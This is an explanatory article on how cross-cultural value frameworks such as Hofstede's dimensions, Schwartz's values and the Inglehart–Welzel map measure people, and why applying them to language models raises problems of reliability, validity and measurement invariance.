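# Measuring Cultural Value Orientations in Language Models: Theory, Methods and Validity

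## How cultural values are defined and measured in people

Cross-cultural psychology studies how people in different societies differ in what they think, feel and care about. Since the 1970s, researchers in the field have built questionnaires that place whole populations on scales, such as from collectivist to individualist or from traditional and religious to secular. More recently, researchers have begun to give the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to report that a given model has individualist or secular values.

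A language model did not grow up in a family or country that could have passed cultural values on to it. Saying that it has such values means at least that its answers follow a pattern. Over many questions, it takes the side of some contrast, such as autonomy against obedience, that people in certain populations take more often than people elsewhere. A general preference of this kind is a *cultural value orientation*. Whether the pattern amounts to anything more depends on what the questionnaires measure in people, and the main frameworks disagree about this more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

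Psychologists roughly agree on what a value is. Shalom Schwartz summarized the shared definition in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003), which proposed questions for the European Social Survey. He describes values as beliefs about desirable goals, to which people attach feeling. Values hold across situations, unlike attitudes towards particular things. People also rank their values, and the ranking guides action because most choices serve one value while sacrificing another. His example is going to church, which may express tradition and conformity but mean giving up some pleasure and excitement. A respondent who calls honesty important therefore reveals little until we know which values she ranks below it.

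### Hofstede's six national dimensions

The best-known framework began as a survey of IBM employees in dozens of countries around 1970. The Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede saw that the national averages differed in regular ways, and his 1980 book *Culture's Consequences* described national cultures by their relative positions on four dimensions. He later added a fifth through work with the psychologist Michael Bond, using a questionnaire built on Chinese values, and a sixth based on survey data about happiness, freedom and leisure.

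The current instrument is the Values Survey Module (VSM). Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) has 24 scored questions, four for each dimension, and six more about the respondent's age, sex, schooling, job and nationality. The table shows one question for each dimension, with an answer that raises a country's score. The descriptions follow the summary in Gerlach and Eriksson's *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (2021), a test of the module in 57 countries.

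| Dimension | What a high score means | An answer that raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Less powerful people expect and accept unequal power | Subordinates are often afraid to contradict their boss |
| Individualism (against collectivism) | People look after themselves and their immediate family | Time for personal or home life matters a great deal in a job |
| Masculinity (against femininity) | Society prefers achievement, assertiveness and material reward | Recognition for good performance matters a great deal |
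| Uncertainty avoidance | Ambiguous situations make people uncomfortable | The respondent often feels nervous or tense |
| Long-term orientation | Society encourages thrift and education for the future | Thrift matters a great deal |
| Indulgence (against restraint) | Society allows people to enjoy life freely | Keeping time free for fun matters a great deal |

Several of these questions are not about values in Schwartz's sense. Nervousness is a feeling, and another uncertainty avoidance question concerns the respondent's health. Hofstede chose questions because their national averages were correlated, and then he interpreted the cluster. This is a defensible way to compare countries, but the researcher's broad description of a society goes far beyond the few answers each respondent gives.

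### How four answers become a power distance score

Each dimension has its own formula. The one for power distance, as *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), a study of language models, reproduces it from the 2013 manual, is

power distance = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

Here m07 is the average answer that a country's sample gave to question 7, and so on. All four questions have answers numbered from 1 to 5. For questions 2 and 7, respondents rate how important it would be in an ideal job to have a boss they can respect (question 2) and to be consulted by the boss about their own work (question 7), from 1 for utmost importance to 5 for very little or none. Question 20 is about fear of contradicting the boss, from 1 for "never" to 5 for "always". For question 23, respondents agree (1) or disagree (5) that an organisation in which some subordinates have two bosses should be avoided at all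 cost.

The signs follow from the numbering. Where people care little about being consulted, m07 is high, and the score rises. Where they badly want a boss worthy of respect, m02 is low, and since the formula subtracts it, the score rises again. Take two invented countries:

| | m02 | m07 | m20 | m23 | Score before the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 35(0.6) + 25(1.2) = 51 |
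| Country B | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 35(−0.2) + 25(−0.2) = −12 |

People usually read the scale as running from 0 to 100, so a score of −12 looks odd. The researcher chooses C to bring the scores into a convenient range. With C = 30 the countries get 81 and 18; with C = 12 they get 63 and 0. The survey answers give no reason to prefer either value, because the formula measures only the gap between the countries, which is 63 points whatever C is. The range of 0 to 100 is also a convention. In Hofstede's published *Dimension data matrix* (2015), Malaysia and Slovakia had power distance scores of 104, which the publishers trimmed to 100 for users who prefer a tidy scale.

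The constant C makes it hard to compare a new score with an older one. Asseri and Asseri (2026), who gave the VSM to a language model in *Calibrated to Whom?*, point out that nobody has reported the constants behind the published country scores. The distance between a new sample's score and, say, the published American score therefore has no definite value, because it changes with C. Asseri and Asseri compare only profiles that they collected themselves, so that C cancels out, and *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) leaves the constants out of its formulas for the same reason. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* measures a model's alignment with a country by summing the absolute distances from that country's published scores, so its totals depend on the constants.

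Even if the constants were known, scores would still depend on who answered. Age, education and occupation affect answers, so comparing students in one country with managers in another mixes these effects with the effect of the country. Hofstede's manual requires *matched samples*, meaning groups that resemble one another in every measurable respect except nationality. His design used seven occupational categories in 40 national subsidiaries of one company, which kept the employer and the types of job the same across countries.

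In a 2013 article, *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies*, Hofstede criticized a comparison between new survey results and the original IBM scores. Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa had given an Arabic version of the module to 329 students from seven Arab societies at a university in the United Arab Emirates. They reported as surprising that the results differed from IBM's scores for the Arabic-speaking region, which came from 79 employees questioned in 1967–1969 and 62 more in 1971–1973. Hofstede thought surprise would have been justified only "if the scores had been similar". He considered the comparison among the seven student groups more or less valid because those students resembled one another. He added that new samples usually reproduce the differences between countries but cannot be expected to reproduce the scores.

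The module also requires a group of respondents, and its manual sets a minimum of 20 per country and recommends 50. According to Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module* page, people can calculate their own scores, but the results "do not reveal your culture" because one person's answers mix upbringing with personality, and nobody can separate the two. Schwartz made the same point when he rejected the scale for the European survey, writing that its dimensions distinguish national cultures but not individual persons. Treating a relation between national averages as if it held for individuals is called the *ecological fallacy*.

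By these rules, researchers can conclude from the VSM alone that two sets of answers, collected in the same way, differ by a certain number of points, but not that a model is individualist.

### Schwartz's circle of ten values

Schwartz started from the individual. He reasoned that everybody has to cope with three things, namely the needs of a body, the demands of dealing with other people, and the survival of the group. From these he derived ten basic values that people everywhere should recognise. They fall into four families:

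- openness to change: self-direction, stimulation and hedonism
- conservation: conformity, tradition and security
- self-transcendence: universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (concern for those close by)
- self-enhancement: power and achievement

The main claim of Schwartz's theory is that the ten values form a circle. A person can pursue neighbouring values, such as stimulation and hedonism, in a single action, whereas values on opposite sides, such as stimulation and security, conflict. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023), in *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, compare the arrangement to a colour circle, in which each hue blends into the next and the number of colours named is chosen for convenience. Schwartz later divided the same circle into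 19 narrower values. The theory specifies only the order of the values, not the distances between them.

Schwartz wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) to measure these values. It has versions with 21, 40 and 57 items. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, and respondents rate how much that person is like them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". One portrait for conformity reads "It is important to her never to annoy anyone". Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that people who have never put their values into abstract words can still recognise them in somebody else. The portraits don't mention settings such as work or family, because the values are supposed to hold across settings.

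Some people say "like me" to nearly everything, which distorts raw ratings. Schwartz corrects for this by *centring*, which means subtracting each respondent's average rating over all the portraits from their score on each value. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate the self-direction portraits at 5 on a six-point scale, but Ana's average over the whole questionnaire is 5.4 and Ben's is 3.9. After centring, Ana's self-direction score is −0.4 and Ben's is +1.1. Although they gave the same ratings, self-direction ranks a little below Ana's other values on average and well above Ben's.

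The correction is based on the definition of a value. Borg and Bardi, in an article on centred and raw value ratings, quote Schwartz's argument that trade-offs between values influence behaviour, so researchers should measure each value's relative importance. However, a centred score does not show how strongly a person holds a value in absolute terms, and nobody can score high on all ten values. A respondent who gives every portrait the same rating scores zero on every value.

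Researchers also differ in which average they subtract. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* subtracts the average of the ten value scores, while Schwartz's method subtracts the average of the items. In the 21-item version, universalism has three portraits and every other value has two, so the two averages differ slightly for anyone who rates universalism unusually high or low.

Of the frameworks here, Schwartz's comes closest to explaining what it means for a single respondent to "have" a value. It would mean that the respondent ranks that goal above others across many situations, which can at least be checked for a language model.

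### The World Values Survey and the Inglehart–Welzel map

The third framework grew out of opinion polling. *Values Change the World*, a brochure from the network of social scientists who run the World Values Survey (WVS), describes interviews with representative national samples about religion, gender roles, work, democracy, trust and other topics. The survey began in 1981 and by 2007 had covered 97 societies with almost 90 percent of the world's population. Researchers often combine it with its European sister survey. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), another study of language models, uses a combined dataset of 92 countries whose samples are representative for gender, age, education and religion. These surveys make countries comparable by sampling the whole adult public in each one, whereas Hofstede held occupation constant.

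The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel took ten indicators from hundreds of survey questions and reduced them to two dimensions, which are the axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map of countries.

The first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Respondents rate from 1 to 10 how important God is in their lives, and say whether abortion is ever justifiable, how proud they are of their nationality, and whether more respect for authority would be a good thing. They also choose the qualities they want children to learn, and these choices form an index with obedience and religious faith on one side and independence and determination on the other.

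The second axis runs from survival to self-expression values. It is based on survey answers about happiness, trust in other people, whether homosexuality is ever justifiable, and whether the respondent has signed or might sign a petition, along with an index of priorities for the country. The index separates *materialists*, who put order and stable prices first, from *postmaterialists*, who put free speech and a say in government first.

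*Principal components analysis*, a standard method for summarising many correlated measurements with a few, reduces the ten indicators to two coordinates.

1. The researcher standardises each indicator by subtracting its average over the whole data set and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a 10-point question and a yes-or-no question count alike.
2. The method finds the set of weights for which the weighted sum of the ten indicators varies as much as possible across the data. This is the first component. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first.
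3. The researcher rotates the two components, much as one might turn a sheet of graph paper under a cloud of points, until each indicator counts heavily on one axis and little on the other.
4. A country's coordinate on an axis is its average standardised answers, multiplied by the weights and added up.

Say that an invented country lies, in standard deviations towards the secular side, 1.0 from the average on the importance of God, 0.8 on abortion, 0.6 on the qualities of children, 0.5 on national pride and 0.1 on authority. With invented weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 its coordinate is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.015, or about 0.77. (The other five indicators have weights near zero on this axis, and the example ignores them.)

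Zero on such a map is the average of everyone in the data, so "secular" means more secular than that average. The weights used to calculate positions also come from this data and reflect which opinions tend to go together among people. For instance, people who find God important also tend to be proud of their country. The same weights determine the position of any new respondent, including a language model, whether or not its own answers are correlated in the same way.

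Schwartz had doubts about the index of national priorities even as a measure of people's values. He noted that scores change with the state of the economy. When other researchers replaced the option of fighting rising prices with creating more jobs, the number of respondents classed as materialists changed substantially. The index also measures personal values only indirectly, because it concerns goals for the country. Someone who puts free speech first may be tolerant and open-minded, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government.

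### GLOBE and two contrasts from cultural psychology

The GLOBE project, led by Robert House from the United States, surveyed middle managers in food processing, finance and telecommunications in 62 societies, chiefly to learn how they saw leadership. It measures culture on nine dimensions, several derived from Hofstede's. GLOBE is distinctive in asking managers many questions twice, once about how things are in their society and once about how they should be. For example, managers rate whether followers obey their leaders without question, and then whether they should. The two answers often differ. In a questionnaire that doesn't separate them, a high score for obedience can come from people who approve of it or from people who are only reporting that it is common.

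Cultural psychologists also compare cultures without asking people to rate values. Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama argued in 1991 that people in some cultures, notably North American ones, tend to see the self as *independent*, defined by personal traits, while people in others, notably East Asian ones, tend to see it as *interdependent*, defined by relationships and roles. In one common test, people complete the sentence "I am..." twenty times, and researchers compare how many answers are traits ("curious") and how many are relationships ("a daughter").

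In 2001, Richard Nisbett and colleagues proposed a related contrast between *analytic* and *holistic* thinking. Analytic thinkers attend to an object and its category, while holistic thinkers attend to its surroundings and relations. In a typical task, people see a cow, a chicken and some grass and pick the two that go together. Pairing the cow with the chicken is analytic because both are animals, while pairing it with the grass is holistic because cows eat grass. Neither answer is correct or more flattering, which makes it harder for respondents to present themselves as they would like to be seen.

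### Response bias, reliability and validity

All these instruments are meant to measure a *construct*, the psychologists' word for a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as individualism. Researchers have to infer it from people's answers, which can be distorted by *response bias*, a tendency to favour one end of a scale or one option whatever the question is. *Acquiescent and socially desirable response styles in cross-cultural value surveys* (He, Dominguez Espinosa and colleagues, 2014) covers two familiar forms of this bias, agreeing with everything and giving answers that make the respondent look good.

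A common defence against the bias towards agreeing with every statement is the *reverse-keyed item*, on which agreement counts against the construct. Suppose an obedience scale has two statements, "Children should do as they are told" and "Children should question their parents", each rated from 1 to 5. Someone who strongly agrees with everything marks 5 on both. The researcher flips the second answer to a 1, so the average is 3, whereas two statements keyed the same way would have produced a 5. The researcher will no longer mistake the bias for a strong belief in obedience, but could still mistake it for a moderate one.

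The power distance formula has the same property. Because it subtracts one answer from another, a respondent who picks option 1 throughout and one who picks option 4 throughout both score exactly C. If the researcher has set C at 50, both appear to have a middling view of authority.

*Reliability* is how far repeated or equivalent measurements give the same result. One check is to give people the same questionnaire again a few weeks later and correlate the two sets of scores. Another is to see whether the questions on a scale agree with one another, usually with a statistic named Cronbach's alpha. For k standardised questions whose average correlation with one another is r,

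alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Researchers commonly want an alpha of at least 0.70, which for a four-question scale requires an average correlation between questions of about 0.37. Gerlach and Eriksson gave three of the VSM 2013 scales to 22,863 people, most of them students, and computed alpha across the 57 country averages. Alpha was 0.31 for indulgence, 0.04 for individualism and −0.71 for power distance. By the same formula, the power distance result means that its four questions had an average correlation of about −0.12, so countries that scored high on one tended, if anything, to score low on the others.

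The PVQ does better, though its alphas describe agreement among individuals within a sample, so they aren't strictly comparable. Schwartz reports an average alpha of 0.57 for the 21-item version and 0.77 for the 57-item version. An alpha of 0.57 is below the usual threshold, but with only two portraits per value, it implies that the two correlate at roughly 0.4.

A reliable score is not necessarily valid. *Validity* is how far a score supports the interpretation placed on it. To establish *construct validity*, researchers check whether scores behave as the theory predicts. Schwartz's circle is useful because it makes many predictions at once. For example, if religious people score highest on tradition, their scores on the other values should fall steadily in both directions around the circle, down to hedonism. Schwartz reports that this is the usual pattern. *Criterion validity* is narrower.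 It is how well a score predicts something outside the test, such as whether people with high tradition scores attend religious services. Comparisons between countries also require *measurement invariance*, meaning that a question relates to the construct in the same way in every group.

Hofstede had answered earlier complaints about low alphas by arguing that the validity of his country scores was well established, so the scales had to be reliable. Gerlach and Eriksson tested this by correlating their new country scores with the published ones. The correlations were 0.28 for indulgence, 0.23 for individualism and 0.17 for power distance. A correlation of 0.17 means that the two sets of power distance scores share about 3 percent of their variation. Comparing the new scores with those that other researchers had pooled from studies of the 2000s did not solve the problem either (0.14 for power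 distance, 0.41 for individualism), which counts against the idea that the correlations were low only because national cultures had changed since 1970.

Gerlach and Eriksson's respondents were young, and many had probably never had a boss, which is a weakness when the questionnaire is about work. Yet on a separate measure of how much people value autonomy, the same samples' scores correlated at 0.65 with those from the nationally representative WVS, so the samples did represent their countries to some extent. Gerlach and Eriksson blame the 2013 questionnaire. Only one of its four power distance questions, about having two bosses, resembles a question from the original scale, and its answers correlated best with the published scores, at 0.54.

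A language model's answers to the VSM 2013 may be far from a country's published profile. A few hundred students from that country might well be just as far from it if they answered the same 24 questions.

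## Why there is no standard method for language models

Psychologists could repair the VSM 2013 by writing more internally consistent questions, but researchers who study language models would still have no agreed method, because they disagree about what a model's score describes. The rules for comparing human populations also have no obvious counterpart when one of the respondents is a language model.

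### Four readings of one answer

Suppose a researcher puts the WVS question about the importance of God, with its scale from 1 to 10, to a model in four ways and gets these invented answers:

| What the researcher does | Answer | What the answer describes |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the question with nothing added | 3 | The model's default orientation |
| Tells the model to answer as a person from Egypt | 10 | Its simulation of a population |
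| Asks what average Egyptians gave in the survey | 9 | Its knowledge of a culture |
| Asks the plain question again after a friendly greeting | 5 | The default plus the effect of a prompt, here 2 points |

A paper could report any of these numbers as the model's score for religiosity. The model can roughly predict how Egyptians answer, but it gives a different answer by default and exaggerates theirs when told to play an Egyptian.

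Real models show similar gaps, at least with facts. In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) collected 327 questions in Portuguese that anyone who grew up in Portugal should be able to answer, such as who the first king was. The questions don't name the country. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 36 percent right. It got 78 percent when told to assume the context of Portuguese culture, so it had much of the knowledge but did not take Portugal as the setting without that instruction.

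They also compared the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, an open model from Meta, with Gervásio, a version of it trained further for European Portuguese. Gervásio led by 40 percent to 26 without the instruction, but Llama led by 63 percent to 61 with it. The extra training apparently changed which country the model's answers reflected by default, but hardly changed its knowledge. A researcher who ran only one condition would have reached a different conclusion about whether the training had worked, depending on which condition it was.

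The effect of the prompt can be as large as the differences researchers want to measure. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map to twelve models between May and July 2026, using prompts in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B, a small open model, by up to 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between countries. Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, moved by only 0.1. A model that moves as far as Mistral-7B did may have no single default orientation, only an average over the prompts researchers chose.

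Even the neutral prompts in that study do not separate a model's default orientation from its simulation of a human being. They told the model that it was a human being, in some versions an "average" or "typical" one. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored 3.66 on the axis from survival to self-expression, where the average country lies at about 0.4. We cannot tell from the score alone whether GPT-4o has a strong default preference for self-expression or simulates an average human being badly.

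### Relations between countries and relations between people

Hofstede derived his dimensions from correlations between national averages. The same answers can correlate quite differently among individuals, and assuming that they correlate the same way is the ecological fallacy. In the invented data below, three people in each of three countries rate two features of a job from 1 to 10. The first number is the importance of time for personal life, and the second is the importance of interesting work.

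| | First person | Second person | Third person | Country average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1, 7 | 4, 4 | 7, 1 | 4, 4 |
| Country B | 2, 8 | 5, 5 | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |
| Country C | 3, 9 | 6, 6 | 9, 3 | 6, 6 |

The two questions correlate perfectly, at +1, across the country averages, but at −0.8 across the nine people. People who want time for themselves care less about interesting work, but everybody in country C rates both a little higher than people in country A do. A researcher who saw only the averages would reasonably combine the two questions into one dimension and call it individualism. That researcher would expect a person who rates personal life at 7 to rate interesting work at about 7, but the one such person in the table rates it at 1.

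Tests of independent and interdependent selves can distinguish populations even though individuals' results on different tests barely correlate. A model's answers might follow the pattern between countries, the pattern among individuals, or neither. A researcher who scores them with Hofstede's formula assumes that they follow the pattern between countries.

Researchers have long disputed whether the formula is sound even for countries. In 2002 Brendan McSweeney published a critique of Hofstede in *Human Relations*, subtitled "A triumph of faith – a failure of analysis". Among other things, he objected to drawing conclusions about whole nations from surveys inside one company, and to what he saw as a belief that national culture alone causes people's behavior. In *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013), he extended his criticism to GLOBE and to researchers who apply national scores below the national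 level.

Hofstede (2002), in *Dimensions do not exist*, replied that he had measured differences between nations, which required only equivalent samples from each nation. While teaching in Lausanne from 1971 to 1973, he had given some of the IBM questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries and many organisations, all answering in English. The main national differences appeared again, so neither working at IBM nor the translation of the questions could explain them. By 2001 he had listed more than 400 significant correlations between his country scores and other data. He used to tell new students that culture doesn't exist, and he wrote that dimensions are also constructs, which researchers should drop once they stop helping to explain and predict behaviour.

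The Lausanne data are a good answer to the complaint about a single company. The 400 correlations are harder to judge without knowing how many others researchers tried. Hofstede conceded that different replications confirmed different dimensions. Although Minkov had co-written the 2010 edition of Hofstede's popular textbook, he went further in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* (2017), judging that the model "rests partly on faith" and that nobody had fully replicated it.

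Hofstede's reply to McSweeney offers little help with language models, because he defends the scores by what they predict about countries, such as wealth and income inequality, and a model has neither. Geert Hofstede BV also requires matched samples for the VSM, and it is hard to say which group of people would match a chatbot in age, schooling and job.

### A person, a sample or a body of text

There is no standard method partly because it is hard to decide what kind of respondent a model is. If it is like a person, it is an unusually suggestible one, and Hofstede's dimensions, which compare countries, can't be used to score a single person.

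Some researchers treat a model as a sample. They put the same question to it 50 times and count 50 respondents, which on paper satisfies the VSM's minimum of 20. Survey statisticians have a formula for why this fails. When answers come in clusters, such as several from one household, the effective number of answers is the actual number divided by the *design effect*,

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

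where n is the number of answers in a cluster and ρ (rho) is how strongly answers within it resemble one another. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, who tested models on 225 short scenarios, ran most of them 30 times per scenario, or 6,750 answers per model. With randomness switched off, a model's 30 answers to a scenario were nearly identical. With ρ close to 1 the design effect is about 30, so the 6,750 answers carry little more information than 225. A researcher who counted them all as independent would understate the margin of error by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30.

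Some models' answers vary little even with the randomness left on. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models 20 times each at the default settings. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77 percent of the questions it answered, GPT-5.5 on 54 percent and DeepSeek V4 on 15 percent. Even DeepSeek's variation may not be the kind a survey needs. People's answers differ with their age, faith, income and experience, whereas a model's repeated answers to one prompt differ because the program draws its words partly at random.

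A third possibility is that a model resembles the body of text from which it learned. This best fits the model's origins, since many people wrote that text and a prompt can bring out different parts of it. It would also support Branco and colleagues' objection that matching a model to one country's survey profile implies that it can handle only one culture. But developers train models further on how to answer, and someone has to elicit an opinion on a topic such as God because a body of text does not hold one.

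The right comparison probably depends on what the score is meant to describe. A model's default orientation is at best comparable to a single respondent's, but a simulated population should behave like a sample of respondents, so the spread of its answers matters as much as the average.

### How equal values can give unequal scores

Suppose these questions are settled and a researcher wants to compare a model's average with a country's. The comparison assumes measurement invariance, which psychologists usually express with a small equation for each question:

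x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the answer and η (eta) is the respondent's position on the construct, such as how strongly she values obedience. The *loading* λ (lambda) is how much the answer rises when η rises by one unit. The *intercept* τ (tau) is the expected answer when η is zero, and ε (epsilon) is random error. The table gives expected answers on a 10-point scale for three invented groups.

| | τ | λ | Answer when η = 4 | Answer when η = 6 |
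|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Group B | 3.5 | 1 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Group C | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 |

When η is 4, people in all three groups value obedience equally, but they answer 6, 7.5 and 4. People in group B may think it polite to sound respectful, which adds 1.5 to every answer. In group C, the translators may have chosen a word only loosely connected to obedience, so answers rise half as fast.

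Sokolov (2021), in *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, describes the three levels that researchers test:

- *Configural invariance* means that the same questions are related to the construct in every group.
- *Metric invariance* means that the loadings are equal too, as in groups A and B. Researchers can then compare how the construct varies and how it relates to other things, but not its averages.
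- *Scalar invariance* means that the intercepts are equal as well, and only then can researchers compare averages.

A country's place on the Inglehart–Welzel map is an average, so by this standard it needs scalar invariance.

To test for metric invariance, researchers estimate the loadings from how answers vary together within each group. They then force the loadings to be equal across groups and check whether the equations fit the data much worse. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) proposes the same check for people and language models. If the loadings or intercepts differ significantly, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in language models, if they have it at all.

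The method needs answers that vary, which language models may not give. In the study by Nguyen and Ahmad, GPT-4o and three other models gave the highest rating, 10, every time they rated how far homosexuality is justifiable. The equation gives 10 with τ = 2, λ = 1 and η = 8, but also with τ = 10 and λ = 0, in which case the answer does not depend on the construct. If the answer is always 10, repeating the question cannot distinguish the two cases. Researchers can get variation by pooling many models, but they then need to show that the pooled answers have the same structure as human ones.

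### The dispute over invariance among human researchers

The surveys that supply the human data for these comparisons often fail tests of measurement invariance themselves. According to Wightman and colleagues, the political scientists Alemán and Woods found in 2016 that value orientations from the WVS lacked configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016), the sociologist Maksim Rudnev recalls that when he tried something similar with the self-expression index, his statistical models never reached a solution because the countries differed too much.

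Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, tested a related index that Welzel had built from WVS questions about autonomy, choice, equality and voice. The index was not invariant across countries or larger cultural zones, and it mixed several value dimensions. According to Didenko and colleagues, Sokolov found that only the part about choices such as abortion was comparable between countries.

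Welzel keeps the index and rejects the test. He and Inglehart argued in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016) that researchers should judge a measure's validity by its links to things outside the questionnaire. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complained that scholars discard constructs that correlate strongly with outside variables merely because the questions don't correlate well with one another.

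The argument relies on the distinction between reflective and formative constructs. A *reflective* construct causes the answers to the questions that measure it, so those answers should agree. A *formative* construct is made up of its parts, which needn't move together, as with rents and bread prices in a cost-of-living index. If emancipative values are formative, weak correlations between the answers are not a problem.

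Welzel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Non-invariance?* that loadings can differ between countries simply because survey scales have limits. If nearly everyone in a country answers 9 or 10, the answers can't vary together much, so the loadings differ from those of a country in the middle of the scale, even if people in both countries understand the question the same way.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, answered that Welzel's side had not given enough theoretical reason to call values formative, and that statisticians have methods designed for answers in ordered categories. Their third and most damaging objection is that checking a measure by its correlations with outside variables already assumes that its scores are comparable. If people in democracies valued free choice no more than anybody else but were more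 willing to tell an interviewer that abortion can be justified, the intercept for that question would be higher in democracies, and the index would correlate with democracy for that reason alone.

Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) maintained in *Against the Mainstream* that failed tests are an artefact of differing averages on closed scales, and offered a mathematical proof.

Neither side has won outright. The objection about circularity seems right, but a failed test does not show how large the error is. In a 2021 article, Sokolov cites earlier work, some of it by Meuleman, arguing that the bias often leaves country rankings and other conclusions intact. He also accepts one measure of attitudes to democracy as formative because of how it correlates with other variables.

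Whichever side of this dispute is right, researchers are not yet justified in reading a language model's coordinates as values. On the critics' view, they would first have to show scalar invariance between people and models. On Welzel's view, they would have to show that the coordinates are linked to something outside the questionnaire. The links that support the index are with features of societies, such as how democratic they are, so researchers would have to find new ones for models, most plausibly in how models behave when they are not answering a questionnaire.

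### Whom a model compares itself with

Intercepts can also shift when respondents compare themselves with the people around them. In 2002 the psychologist Steven Heine and colleagues named this the *reference-group effect*. Suppose that true obedience, on a scale from 1 to 10, averages 8 in one country and 4 in another. Asked how obedient they are, people start from 5, near the middle of the scale, and add or subtract their distance from their own country's average. A person whose true level is 6 then answers 3 in the first country and 7 in the second. Both countries average 5, so the survey misses the four-point difference between them.

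The Portrait Values Questionnaire invites respondents to compare themselves with other people, since they rate how much a described person is like them. We at least know where to look for a human respondent's comparison group, but a model's could be the people whose writing it learned from, its typical users, or other chatbots. Prompts that call the model an average human being make this worse, because someone who took that literally would compare an average person with average people and score in the middle on everything.

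Some questions depend less on whom respondents compare themselves with. People know whether they have signed a petition, for example, whatever their neighbours have done. But this question is especially odd for a language model, because a model has never signed a petition. Asking respondents to choose between two courses of action, or to rank values against one another, avoids self-rating. With rating scales, a researcher could name a comparison group in the prompt and check whether the answers change.

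### What researchers have done without a standard

Most researchers have left these issues open. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 90 papers on culture in language models and found that none explicitly defined culture. Instead, the papers used demographic proxies, such as nationality, or semantic ones, such as values or food. In *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2025) surveyed 127 publications and likewise found no shared understanding of culture. Their working definition covers the collective ideas, shared language and social practices that arise from people's interactions within a society. Values are one of many elements they list under it, alongside dialects, norms and artefacts.

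Not every study needs to define culture. A researcher can report that a model's answers are closest to the Dutch averages without a definition, but she needs one to conclude that the model has absorbed Dutch culture or is biased against another culture.

The lack of evidence on reliability is more serious. Didenko and colleagues compared fourteen tests of values or culture in language models. Five give human questionnaires directly to models, five use newly written questions, and four draw on existing surveys or collections of items. Only three came with statistics on whether repeated measurements agree. They write that some of the others relied on an assumption that results would be stable.

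This review introduces a new test and presents stability as its main advantage, so its writers had an interest in finding fault with the other tests. Its count is also strict, since it leaves out STONIC, which compares several ways of eliciting values from the same model and which the review itself describes as closely concerned with reliability. Including STONIC would bring the count to four out of fourteen, which would still be a poor record.

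The review also makes the fair point that nobody can translate scores between Hofstede's, Schwartz's, and Inglehart and Welzel's frameworks, but it goes too far in concluding that comparing tests across them is meaningless. Researchers could still check whether models that rank high on Schwartz's self-direction also rank high on the preference for independence in children on Inglehart and Welzel's map. Agreement would be some evidence that both tests measure the same thing.

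One of the three reliability statistics comes from Nguyen and Ahmad, who calculate a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question. They add the standard deviation of a model's answers across repeated runs to the standard deviation across 30 versions of the prompt, then divide the sum by the standard deviation of all the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42 percent), including six of the ten questions for GPT-4o.

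The ratio depends on which other models are in the study. If a model's answers vary by 0.5 points in total, its ratio is 0.25 when the models' averages spread by 2 points, and 1.25 when they spread by 0.4. A model's answers can therefore count as noisy merely because the models agree. Nguyen and Ahmad themselves warn that a low ratio does not prove validity, since a model could answer consistently for reasons unrelated to any human value.

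### Whether survey statistics are the right target

Branco and colleagues would abandon survey statistics altogether and instead test models on what insiders know, using questions that don't reveal which country they are about. They argue that what a group regards as its own culture often has little to do with the divisions by class or education that some studies use. For example, Portuguese people love fado, Portugal's traditional song, whatever their schooling.

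Their results support part of this. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55 percent on a comparison set of 232 questions, with or without the instruction about Portuguese culture. Because most of those questions name the country, they could not test whether the model would take Portugal into account unprompted. But the alternative measures knowledge rather than values. A model that could name every Portuguese king might advise parents to put obedience before independence, or the reverse. The example of fado shows that surveys miss other parts of culture, but it does not show that values are no part of it.

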